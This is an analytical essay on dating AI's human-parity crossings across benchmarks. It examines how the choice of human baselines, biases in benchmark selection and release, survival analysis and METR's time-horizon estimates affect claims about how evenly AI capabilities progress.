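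In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017), two members of the Microsoft team, explain why Microsoft's and IBM's figures differed. IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment, and IBM picked the best of them by their results on the test itself. They could apparently also hear whole conversations, which would help with unfamiliar names and ways of speaking. Microsoft's transcribers heard separate snippets, as the machine did. Stolcke and Droppo accept that IBM came closer to the limit of human accuracy, but point out that more transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would do better still. Microsoft had wanted to measure how well professionals do in their ordinary work.

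Both are reasonable to measure. IBM's results also show how much the human level depends on picking the best transcriber. Its three transcribers averaged a word error rate of 5.7% on Switchboard before the check and 5.3% after it. IBM's system, at 5.5%, was therefore better than the average unchecked transcript but worse than the average checked one.

Microsoft matched IBM's 5.1% human error rate on Switchboard in August 2017, according to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017). Matching human performance on CallHome took until May 2021, when *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reported an error rate of 6.8%, equal to that of IBM's best transcriber.

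| Test | People who set the line | Human error | AI result | Parity date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Median of five untrained people | 19% | 15.3% | 2012 |
| ImageNet | One annotator, 500 practice images | 5.1% | 4.5% | 2015 |
| ImageNet (stricter scoring) | Best of five trained labellers | 2.7% | 4.5% | 2020 at the earliest |
| Switchboard | Professionals on an ordinary job | 5.9% | 5.8% | October 2016 |
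| Switchboard | Best of three, after checking | 5.1% | 5.1% | August 2017 |
| CallHome | Professionals on an ordinary job | 11.3% | 11.0% | October 2016 |
| CallHome | Best of three, after checking | 6.8% | 6.8% | May 2021 |

Replacing Microsoft's human baseline with IBM's moves the parity date by ten months on Switchboard and by four years and seven months on CallHome. Voronoi's graphic gives the year as 2017, which fits IBM's baseline; Microsoft's baseline would give 2016.

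Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech*, used another baseline, comparing a system's 5.0% error rate on Switchboard with a human rate of about 5.5%. AI had still not reached the older human figure of 4% in May 2021, when Tüske and colleagues reported a best result of 4.3%. They noted that their system had an advantage because most of the Switchboard test speakers also appear in its training data. Stolcke and Droppo had earlier found that this overlap had little effect, since the few speakers who were new to the machine were harder for it and for human transcribers by about the same amount.

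### The human range in years

In 2020 AI Impacts published a series of estimates of how long AI took to get from beginner level to the top human level in various activities. The results are very uneven:

- about 3 years for ImageNet
- about 20 years for the video game StarCraft, up to high professional level
- over 30 years for Go
- over 30 years for English draughts
- about 50 years for chess

AI Impacts (2020) gives these as rough durations, and the early dates are often guesses. For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs reached beginner level before 1987. This estimate relies on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go wiki, because early programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings. The date for the top of the range is firmer, because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017. By October,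 a newer version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100.

The six benchmarks with parity dates up to 2023 all reached parity within eight years. In each of these four games, AI took longer than that to go from the level of weak players to that of strong ones. This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because nobody would choose a beginner as the human baseline for Go, and much of the progress in games came in decades when AI was improving slowly.

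A fairer test is to change which people set the human level on one benchmark, keeping the AI systems and the other five benchmarks the same. Voronoi dates human parity on ImageNet to 2015, and its six parity dates span eight years, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. If untrained people set the human level for ImageNet, its date becomes 2012, the range grows to eleven years and the standard deviation rises to 3.3. If the best of Shankar and colleagues' labellers sets it, the date becomes 2020, the range shrinks to six years and the standard deviation falls to 2.0. This uncertainty about one benchmark is too large to support a claim that AI has become more or less even by a year or two.

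### Are the baselines good enough?

Some critics think the human scores are too poor to support any claim of parity. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) made this case about language tests in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* At the time, systems were ahead of people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks, and the human entry ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard.

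One complaint is that people and machines did not take the same test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions in SuperGLUE, the best of the leading systems scored 92.4% and people scored 89.0%. But the people answered only 100 questions, about 3% of the test set. A sample that small has a margin of error of roughly six points, so the machine's 3.4-point lead could easily be luck.

Workers on ReCoRD, a reading task, earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those on several other SuperGLUE tasks earned $23.75. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay made people careless, which is plausible, but they did not test this by paying anyone more. The human score on SQuAD 1.1 probably understated people's ability, because it came from comparing one worker's answer with those of the others.

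They also found mistakes in the official answers. One BoolQ question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer is yes, so someone who reads the passage properly is marked wrong.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability, but also that no one had shown people to be better. Their examples predate 2023 and are weak evidence of how good today's models are. They still matter for the old parity dates, because several of those dates come from the same tests.

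According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary, Wei and colleagues argued in 2025 that existing human baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI, and they offered a checklist for improving them.

Errors in the human baselines distort the spread of dates only if they differ between benchmarks. If every baseline were so weak that AI crossed it two years early, the spread would still be correct. But some benchmarks used hurried crowd workers, others used a vote of five people, and ImageNet used a researcher who had practised, so the errors differ and don't cancel.

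### Using the same kind of people everywhere

A defender of parity dates could answer that the problem comes from using different groups of people for different benchmarks. If researchers always used the same tier, such as typical professionals or the best available experts, the dates would at least put the domains in a consistent order.

The Switchboard and CallHome speech tests are a good check on how the choice of humans affects measured unevenness, because the same teams of people transcribed both. Measured against Microsoft's professionals, AI reached parity on both tests in October 2016, so this baseline shows no unevenness between the two kinds of conversation. Measured against IBM's best transcriber, AI reached parity on Switchboard in August 2017 and on CallHome in May 2021, a gap of three years and nine months.

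IBM's more careful procedure produced a human error rate about 14% lower than Microsoft's on Switchboard and 40% lower on CallHome. A stronger human baseline delays all the parity dates by the same amount only if AI takes equally long to close the extra gap in each domain, and there is no reason to expect that.

The choice of humans can even change which benchmark AI reached human level on first, as Go and ImageNet show. AI passed beginners at Go before 1987 and untrained people on ImageNet in 2012, so Go came first by at least 25 years. Measured against top humans, ImageNet came first, in 2015, and Go followed in 2017. If the ImageNet standard is instead the best of Shankar and colleagues' labellers, Go is first again, by about three years.

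Ke Jie and the top human on ImageNet are probably not in the same tier, either. Ke Jie was the best player of Go, a game that many people devote their lives to. The top human on ImageNet had practiced on 500 pictures, and AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how well a talented person could do with serious training, since few people practice sorting photographs into 1,000 categories.

Some tiers of human skill hardly exist in some domains. Ordinary people do so badly on specialist science questions that a model could outscore them by guessing, and there are no recognised experts to recruit for everyday skills such as seeing which way a flag is blowing. A consistent tier is more useful within a narrower group of domains, where the same people can meaningfully take every test. Speech transcription is one such case, but a report still has to state the tier along with the spread.

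Most of the data needed for a wider comparison don't exist. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab sorts people into tiers, such as Average Human and Domain Expert, to place them on a common scale with AI models, but it has only two to four scores for most tiers. The scores for average people come mostly from tests of common sense, while those for skilled generalists come mostly from hard science tests.

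## How benchmark release dates bias the picture

Better human baselines would solve only part of the problem with parity dates. A benchmark gets a parity date only if somebody publishes it and AI later reaches the human score, and researchers mostly publish tests that current models fail. Tests without parity dates differ systematically from the rest, and leaving them out can make AI look as if it is catching up faster, or more evenly, than it is.

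### Benchmarks that AI has not passed yet

Like the Dynabench charts, any list of solved benchmarks leaves out recent ones that AI takes a long time to solve. The resulting bias can be large even if AI takes as long to solve new benchmarks as it took to solve old ones.

Suppose researchers release ten benchmarks every year from 2016 to 2025. AI takes one year to reach parity on one of the ten, two years on another, and so on up to ten years. The pattern is the same every year, so the true average lag is always 5.5 years. Someone counts the solved benchmarks at the end of 2026.

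| Release year | Solved by 2026 | Lags of the solved benchmarks | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10 of 10 | 1 to 10 years | 5.5 years |
| 2020 | 6 of 10 | 1 to 6 years | 3.5 years |
| 2024 | 2 of 10 | 1 or 2 years | 1.5 years |

The average lag falls by half a year with each release year, though nothing about AI or the tests has changed. If the same person recounted in 2034, the average lag for the 2024 benchmarks would also be 5.5 years.

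Leaving out unsolved benchmarks shrinks both spreads, the spread of parity dates more than the spread of lags. The true parity dates of all 100 benchmarks run from 2017 to 2035, with a standard deviation of 4.1 years. The 55 solved by 2026 have dates from 2017 to 2026, with a standard deviation of 2.4 years. For the lags, the standard deviation falls only from 2.9 to 2.4 years.

A list of solved benchmarks would also show one reaching human-level performance in 2017, two in 2018 and ten in 2026. This apparent acceleration comes only from growth in the number of benchmarks.

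### Benchmarks that models have to fail

Researchers rarely publish a test that models already pass, so a benchmark's parity date rarely comes before its release date. BIG-Bench Hard's creators explicitly excluded such tasks when they selected from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes how they removed every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater, along with tasks that had no human score or no simple way of marking answers. This left 23 tasks.

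AI had therefore reached parity on some BIG-Bench tasks by 2022, but a chart that includes only BIG-Bench Hard shows none of those crossings. According to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4, released in 2023, did about as well as people or better on 17 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard.

This selection affects the spread of dates most, because it hides the domains where AI got ahead early. If AI overtook people at some task in 2012 but nobody built a test for it until 2020, the designers would probably notice that models pass easily, and either abandon the test or make it harder. If they abandoned it, the domain would have no parity date. If they made it harder, AI might pass the new version in 2022, ten years after it overtook people at the original task.

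Something like the first case seems to have happened with summarization and translation. Jason Wei says in *Successful language model evals* that language models got good at both faster than researchers could develop good tests. So the earliest crossings, as well as the latest ones, tend to be missing from the record. The effect on lags is smaller. The rule removes lags of zero or less, which makes the average lag a little too long.

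There are exceptions, such as GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4 was already ahead of the skilled non-experts when the benchmark came out. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from a research group that tracks AI progress, Greg Burnham points out that models can improve so much during a benchmark's development that they solve it by release. Epoch AI saw some of this with MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Tom Adamczewski, who worked on it, says models can now do many of the tasks from the project's early phase. Burnham thinks a benchmark that is solved by release is still worth publishing, because the result shows where AI stands. If more researchers published such benchmarks, early crossings would be easier to find.

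### How far ahead designers aim

Benchmark designers require models to fail, and they also choose, within limits, how badly. This choice affects how long the benchmark lasts.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) documents this process unusually well. It introduces a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, written by experts from around the world, with a $500,000 prize pool to encourage good ones. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it, and only questions that the models failed went forward. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which human reviewers then narrowed down. In the first published results, models scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Phan and colleagues call these low scores "partially by design" and thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025.

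Benchmark designers are now commonly advised to aim for low scores. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. It also cites a more extreme suggestion from Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that a model three times as good as today's would still score zero.

A simple formula shows why the aim matters. If d is the distance from the best model's score at release to the human baseline, and v is the speed at which models improve on the test, then

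L = d / v

If the distance is 40 points and AI improves by 20 points a year, the lag is two years. If the designers had built a test with a distance of 20 points, the lag would be one year at the same rate of progress. A shorter lag may therefore reflect faster progress, a less ambitious test, or both. Real scores don't rise in a straight line, but the same ambiguity remains.

The human baseline limits how large designers can make d. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes that writing really hard questions takes people who work at or near the limit of human ability in the subject. As models approach that limit, the gap between them and the best people shrinks, so new tests of expert knowledge will tend to have short lags even if progress is no faster than before. Those short lags would be evidence that AI is getting close to people in those subjects, but not that it is getting close in all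 subjects at once.

Choosing questions because a model failed them can also create a false appearance of progress. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 gives the example of designers who test a model on a large pool of questions and keep only the 30% it gets wrong. That model scores 0% on the finished benchmark. If its mistakes were pure chance, an equally good new model would be expected to score 70%.

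As shash42 acknowledges, real mistakes are not purely random, and models often fail the same questions, so the actual rebound should be smaller. *Humanity's Last Exam* shows a mild rebound. Models had failed the questions before submission yet scored above zero on the finished test, which Phan and colleagues attribute to random variation in the answers. Any such rebound shortens the lag.

If most designers aim about equally far ahead, the lags become similar and the lag spread shrinks. The date spread can grow or shrink, because parity dates start to follow publication dates. If AI reached parity on every benchmark two years after publication, a biology test published six years after a mathematics test would also reach parity six years later, regardless of which subject AI was better at.

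Some researchers describe the current situation in similar terms. The host of Epoch AI's podcast says that most benchmarks now saturate within months, while very good ones may last a year or two. Burnham cites GPQA as a durable test, which came out at the end of 2023 and lasted about two years.

### When a new version restarts the clock

By July 2019, little more than a year after GLUE's release, the best model scored 88.4 on it, above the human score of 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder successor in response.

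To build SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues asked other researchers for task ideas and received about 30 proposals. A task had to be too hard for existing systems but manageable for most college-educated English speakers. They tried the candidates on people and on a system built on BERT, a leading language model at the time, and removed tasks that were too easy for the machine or too hard for untrained people. SuperGLUE's eight tasks include the two hardest from GLUE.

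*The Benchmark Ceiling* reports that AI passed the human level on SuperGLUE within eighteen months of its release, or by about the end of 2020. GLUE and SuperGLUE therefore appear on a chart as two benchmarks with short lags. Counting them as one domain, English language understanding, and measuring from GLUE's release until AI passed SuperGLUE gives a lag of about two and a half years.

The restart is even more obvious for RTE, one of the tasks that moved from GLUE to SuperGLUE. The task is to judge whether one statement follows from another, and its examples come from a series of competitions described in papers from 2006 to 2009. When GLUE came out, models got about 56% of the answers right, which is close to guessing. By mid-2019 they got 86.3%, still almost eight points below people. A lag counted from SuperGLUE's release would be at least ten years shorter than one counted from the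 original competitions, no matter when AI closed the rest of the gap.

GLUE's parity date was also less of a milestone than it looked, because the human score was an average over nine tasks and the best model outscored people on only four of them.

Restarting the clock with each new version of a benchmark mainly distorts lags, by replacing one long lag with several short ones. If each version counts as a separate domain, the parity dates also bunch together, as with the English tests on the Dynabench charts. Using one date per domain avoids this, but the date has to come from the first version in every domain or the last version in every domain. Otherwise, AI will appear to have reached human level unusually late in domains with many successor benchmarks.

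### Domains that never get a date

Many domains have no benchmark on which AI could reach parity with humans. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing. The benchmarks in the study covered hardly any of the key skills of either.

Cost is a large part of the reason. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easier to train models on them. It adds that researchers may favor benchmarks in domains where progress is likely within months of publication. If so, most of the available evidence would come from domains where AI is improving quickly.

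The selection rules of individual benchmarks fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues rejected text-writing tasks whose automatic scores didn't match human judgment, and *Humanity's Last Exam* banned open-ended questions. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's earlier comparison of existing benchmarks with the kinds of automation that clinicians said they needed. There were no benchmarks for help with documentation and administration, which was among the most urgent needs.

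Missing domains affect both spreads, but they distort the date spread more. If AI is slowest to reach human level at work that is expensive to test, the latest parity dates are missing and AI looks more even than it is. AI seems likely to be slow in this way at management and nursing. Summarization and translation are also hard to grade, but AI was not especially slow to reach human level at them.

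There is also a bias in the other direction. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that designers now have to look for tasks where models still struggle. In its example, Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture. Models saw the parts and the instruction manual and had to say in which step each part first appears. The best models got around 40% right, while people could apparently do the task in well under half an hour. METR likewise notes that the designers of some visual puzzles deliberately made them harder for AI than for people.

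A list with many such tests would exaggerate AI's weaknesses. METR's concern and Epoch AI's advice are compatible, because a designer may well want a test that models fail today and pass next year. But they have opposite effects on the date spread, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

Some new benchmarks cannot have a parity date in the usual sense, because the human score is zero by design. Epoch AI has built a collection of mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* also suggests testing models on unsolved problems. These tests are useful for finding out how far AI has gone beyond people.

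### What the large samples measured

Individual benchmarks can be misleading in many ways, so parity dates for hundreds of them would help. Three studies have looked at large samples of benchmarks, but none measured human parity.

The largest study, by Ott and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest because its data end around 2022. They took 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, an online database of AI results. Only 1,935 of these (51%) had results from three or more points in time.

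These counts don't show that saturation is becoming more common, though *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* cites them as evidence that it is. The counts have no time trend, and a benchmark can lack later results because nobody was interested in it. Ott and colleagues themselves say that a benchmark can stall because the technology isn't good enough, because researchers have moved on, or because no further improvement is possible.

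They also sorted 1,079 progress curves from the better-documented benchmarks into three groups by shape. In 460 cases scores rose fairly steadily, in 378 they rose early and then levelled off, and in 241 they stayed nearly flat for a long time before jumping. Because scores can jump after a long flat period, extending the current trend is a risky way to guess parity dates for unsolved benchmarks.

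Ott and colleagues treated the best result so far as the ceiling, rather than a human score, because expert values were unavailable for the vast majority of benchmarks. They also estimated from a sample of papers that their database contained only about a third of record-setting results, so the parity date could be too late even for a benchmark with a good human baseline.

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a simpler standard. They collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models, and counted a benchmark as solved if any of the models scored at least 80%. They found that 27 were solved. Of the 25 unsolved benchmarks, 60% came from 2025 and 32% from 2024.

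Deveci and Ataman see this as a sign of rapid saturation. But recent benchmarks will always make up a large share of the unsolved ones, because AI has had less time to solve them. In the example with constant lags, 17 of the 45 unsolved benchmarks, or 38%, come from the last two release years. The real share is 92%, so constant lags of one to ten years fit poorly. Lags on these tests may be short, but the companies also adopted many more benchmarks after 2023 in areas such as mathematics and programming, which would raise the share of recent ones whatever the lags were.

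Human scores differ between benchmarks, so using 80% as the human-level threshold for all of them would make the date AI reached human level too late on some and too early on others.

Akhtar and colleagues, who found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks, deliberately avoided human baselines because these are often missing or inconsistent. They did look at the effect of age, and found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This difference is not statistically significant. In a joint analysis of many factors, age and the number of test questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, while keeping the test questions private made no clear difference. (Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this last result is weak.)

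The small effect of age is surprising. In the constant-lag example, AI has solved 20% of two-year-old benchmarks and all ten-year-old ones. The much flatter pattern in the real data could mean that newer benchmarks saturate faster than older ones did at the same age, or that some benchmarks saturate quickly while the rest take much longer.

A third explanation is that the sample is missing many old, saturated benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues drew heavily on benchmarks that appeared in at least five developer reports from 2022 onwards, and Deveci and Ataman found that companies tend to stop using a benchmark once their models do well on it. A benchmark that was popular in 2018 and solved in 2020 would have had little chance of being included. A single snapshot can't show which explanation is right.

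### Keeping unsolved benchmarks in the count

Survival analysis, a standard set of statistical methods, can account for benchmarks that AI has not passed yet. It estimates how long something takes to happen when it has not yet happened in every case. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They know only that these patients survived at least that long, but this is still useful information. For benchmarks, the event is human parity, and an unsolved benchmark has "survived" from its release until the date of the count.

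The most common method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. For each lag t, it takes the benchmarks that were still unsolved just before t and that researchers have been able to observe for at least t years. Call their number n, and call the number on which AI reaches parity at lag t d. (This d is a count, unlike the distance in the earlier formula.) The estimated share of benchmarks still unsolved after t years is then

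S(t) = S(t − 1) × (1 − d/n)

with S(0) equal to 1. The table applies this to the first five years of the constant-lag example.

| Lag t (years) | Unsolved and observed long enough (n) | Reaching parity (d) | Still unsolved, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 2 | 81 | 9 | 80% |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 70% |
| 4 | 49 | 7 | 60% |
| 5 | 36 | 6 | 50% |

After one year, 90 benchmarks are unsolved. Nine of these are from 2025, and it is too early to know whether AI will solve them in their second year, so the second-year calculation excludes them. AI solves nine of the remaining 81 that year. The share still unsolved after two years is therefore 90% × 72/81, or 80%.

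The last column falls by ten percentage points a year and reaches zero after ten years, which matches the pattern built into the example. The average lag calculated from the full table is 5.5 years, the true value, while the average for the 55 solved benchmarks alone is only 4.0 years.

The same method works on the 2023 version of the Dynabench chart, although it has very few benchmarks. Rounded to whole years, the lags are about one year for GLUE, two for SQuAD 1.1 and SuperGLUE, four for HellaSwag, six for ImageNet and 18 for MNIST. Including the three unsolved benchmarks (GSM8K and HumanEval from 2021, and BIG-Bench Hard from 2022) raises the median lag from three years to four, because an estimated 63% of benchmarks are still unsolved after two years and 42% after four.

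Researchers can test whether lags have shortened by calculating separate curves for older and newer benchmarks and comparing them over the same number of years after release. If 40% of 2016 benchmarks and 70% of 2024 benchmarks were solved within two years of release, the difference would not be due to the newer ones having had less time.

Survival analysis, however, assumes that benchmarks that drop out of observation early would have had the same lags as the rest. This is reasonable if they drop out only because they are new, but if researchers abandon a benchmark because models make no progress on it, the estimated lag will be too short. The method also cannot show when AI will pass the hardest benchmarks, because the survival curve stops above zero if some are still unsolved at the longest lag observed. Nor can it account for tests that nobody published.

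### Testing old models and fixing the list

Running old models on new tests can identify some cases where AI reached human-level performance before the test was released. If a model from 2021 reaches the human score on a test published in 2025, the parity date is 2021 or earlier. Testing the same set of models on every version of a benchmark also reduces the distortion from restarting the timeline with each new version.

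METR already does something similar for software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with people by how long human experts need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes results for models going back to 2019, so the early models have results on tasks that METR put together years later.

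This only works if the old models are still available, and companies do withdraw them. Newer models may also have trained on the test questions, which would make the crossing date too early. Tests like *Humanity's Last Exam* exclude questions that particular models could answer, so those models will score lower than they would have on an ordinary sample of questions, and AI from that period will look weaker than it was. Tests that weren't filtered against any model are better for this purpose.

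Another remedy is for researchers to choose the domains, one test for each, the group of people who set the human level and the rule for dating parity before seeing later results. They would then keep every test on the list, including those AI never passes. They should also keep tests that AI already passes, using old models to date the crossing where possible. If every lag is measured from the same date, the lags and the parity dates have the same spread, because each parity date is that starting date plus a lag.

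Fixed lists of benchmarks become outdated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which analyses 39 models on 14 benchmarks, describes the benchmarks that can separate models as a "moving battery" that changes over time. Akhtar and colleagues warn that governments relying on fixed lists often can't update them quickly enough. This is a bigger problem for ranking the latest models than for dating parity, since a benchmark that no longer separates the best models may already have a good parity date.

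The choice of domains is harder to fix. A list from 2018 might have included several tests of written English and none of operating a computer, and keeping it unchanged would preserve that imbalance. A better list would have to include work that is expensive to grade. Encouragingly, Epoch AI reports that the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human contestants' solutions. Professions where people already judge each other's written work, such as law and journalism, could do the same.

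## Why a shorter gap in years need not be a smaller gap in skill

Even if researchers had good human baselines and a fair list of domains, so that every parity date was correct, the gap between two dates would still be a length of time. Converting it into a gap in skill requires an estimate of how fast AI improves.

### Converting skill into years

In the simplest case, AI improves at the same pace, v, in every domain, and starts a distance dᵢ below the human line in domain i. Its parity date in that domain, counted in years from the start, is

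Tᵢ = dᵢ / v

Dividing all the distances by v also divides their standard deviation by v, so

SD(T) = SD(d) / v

Suppose AI starts 4 points below people in mathematics, 8 in translation and 12 in driving. If it gains 2 points a year in each, it reaches parity after 2, 4 and 6 years, and the dates have a standard deviation of 1.6 years. If it gains 4 points a year, it reaches parity after 1, 2 and 3 years, and the standard deviation is 0.8 years. Doubling the pace halves the spread in dates but leaves the gaps in skill unchanged. At either pace, AI is always 4 points better at mathematics than at translation, relative to people, and 4 points better at translation than at driving.

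A speed-up partway through is more misleading, because it looks like a trend on a single chart. Suppose six domains start 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 points below human level. AI gains one point a year in each domain for six years and two points a year after that, so it reaches parity in years 2, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The crossings are two years apart at first, then one year apart. Anyone looking only at the dates would think AI was becoming more even, but each domain is still two points behind the one before it.

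Something like this may be happening now. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI is speeding up AI research at one leading company. Its central estimate, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that speed-up applied equally to all domains, two domains that would have reached parity a year apart would now do so six months apart, or four to nine months apart across the range. (Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.)

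If AI improves at the same pace v in two domains, the skill gap between them is the gap in years multiplied by v. A list of parity dates doesn't include v, so v has to come from another source.

### When domains improve at different paces

If each domain has its own pace, vᵢ, the parity date becomes Tᵢ = dᵢ / vᵢ. Call the domain where AI is stronger A and the one where it is weaker B. After t years the skill gap between them is

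gap(t) = (d_B − d_A) + (v_A − v_B) × t

The gap in skill widens if AI improves faster in A than in B, even if progress in both has sped up. For AI to become more even, it has to improve fastest where it is weakest.

The gap in years can shrink even while the gap in skill grows. In this invented example, AI starts 4 points below people in mathematics and 6 points below in driving.

| | Slower progress | Faster progress |
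|---|---|---|
| Points gained per year in mathematics | 2 | 6 |
| Points gained per year in driving | 1 | 2 |
| Parity in mathematics | Year 2 | Year 0.7 |
| Parity in driving | Year 6 | Year 3 |
| Gap between parity dates | 4 years | 2.3 years |
| Points above people in mathematics when AI reaches parity in driving | 8 | 14 |

The last row is the pace in mathematics multiplied by the gap in years, v_A × (T_B − T_A). Faster progress shortens the gap between the dates by more than 40%, but it also puts AI much further ahead of people in mathematics by the time it drives as well as they do.

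### METR's comparison across domains

Real distances and paces are hard to find because most benchmarks don't share a unit. METR's 2025 study of nine benchmarks is the best attempt to supply one. It extended the time horizon, METR's measure for software tasks, to other domains. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

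To find the horizon, researchers fit a curve to a model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. With β at 0.6, roughly the average on METR's software tasks, the chance falls to 35% for tasks twice as long as the horizon and 23% for tasks four times as long.

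METR used only published scores for the comparison and ran no new experiments. If separate scores were available for easy and hard tasks, METR could estimate both h and β. If only an overall percentage was available, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce that percentage, given how long the tasks take people. METR also adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. These methods are rough, and METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is noisy.

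In software, science questions and contest mathematics, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. This is close to the simple model with a common pace, if distance is counted in doublings. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings (log₂ 40) and a factor of 100 is 6.6. Multiplying these by the doubling time gives the lag in months.

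| Doubling time | Lag if the horizon is 40 times shorter | Lag if it is 100 times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 37 months | 47 months |
| 4 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| 3 months | 16 months | 20 months |

On METR's original set of software tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). The post *METR Time Horizons* reports that, on the enlarged set released in January 2026, it doubled about every four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and every three months for those from 2025 alone. METR describes computer use as about two years behind, which fits the four-month figure. At the older seven-month pace, the same difference in skill would have been a lag of three to four years.

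METR last updated its software results in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that the doubling time on the previous plot was four months and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

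The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's software data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size in the computer-use horizon alone would change the estimated lag by 1.2 doublings, or about five months if horizons double every four months.

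(These lags are not gaps between parity dates, since a horizon has no human line built in. They are estimates of how long computer use would take to reach the horizon that software had already reached.)

The best score on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks in METR's study, was close to the human score by early 2026, but that doesn't show that computer use has caught up with software. If software horizons were 100 minutes in March 2025, computer-use horizons were between 1 and 2.5 minutes. A year of doubling every four months would take software to 800 minutes and computer use to between 8 and 20. Models could then do well on a test of short computer tasks, even though the ratio between the two horizons hadn't changed.

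### Mathematics and self-driving

Self-driving doesn't fit the common-pace model. METR estimates that the horizon of Tesla's driving software doubles about every 20 months, while the horizon on mock versions of AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students, doubles about every three months. That is about 0.6 doublings a year for driving and 4 for AIME, so the ratio of the AIME horizon to the driving horizon grows about tenfold every year. METR used a different method for driving, based on how long the software runs between failures, so the two horizons are hard to compare directly, but their growth rates are still informative.

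Paces this different would spread out the parity dates even if AI started equally far behind in both domains. Suppose each horizon had to double three times to reach human level. Mathematics would get there in nine months and driving in 60, a gap of 51 months that owes nothing to where they started. If both then improved twice as fast, the gap would fall to 25.5 months. But in both cases, mathematics would be 17 doublings above the human line by the time driving reached it. (Nobody should take 17 doublings literally, since that is a factor of about 130,000 and no mathematics contest has problems that long.)

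### What counts as an equal amount of skill

So far we have assumed that a point of skill, or a doubling, counts the same anywhere on the scale. Parity dates don't need this assumption. They depend only on whether AI scores above or below the human baseline, so stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another doesn't change them. This is an advantage of using dates, but it is also why they can't measure the size of a skill gap.

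Whether a gap is growing can depend on the scale used to measure it. If the time horizons are 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, then after each doubles three times they are 800 and 16 minutes. The ratio is still 50, but the difference has grown from 98 minutes to 784.

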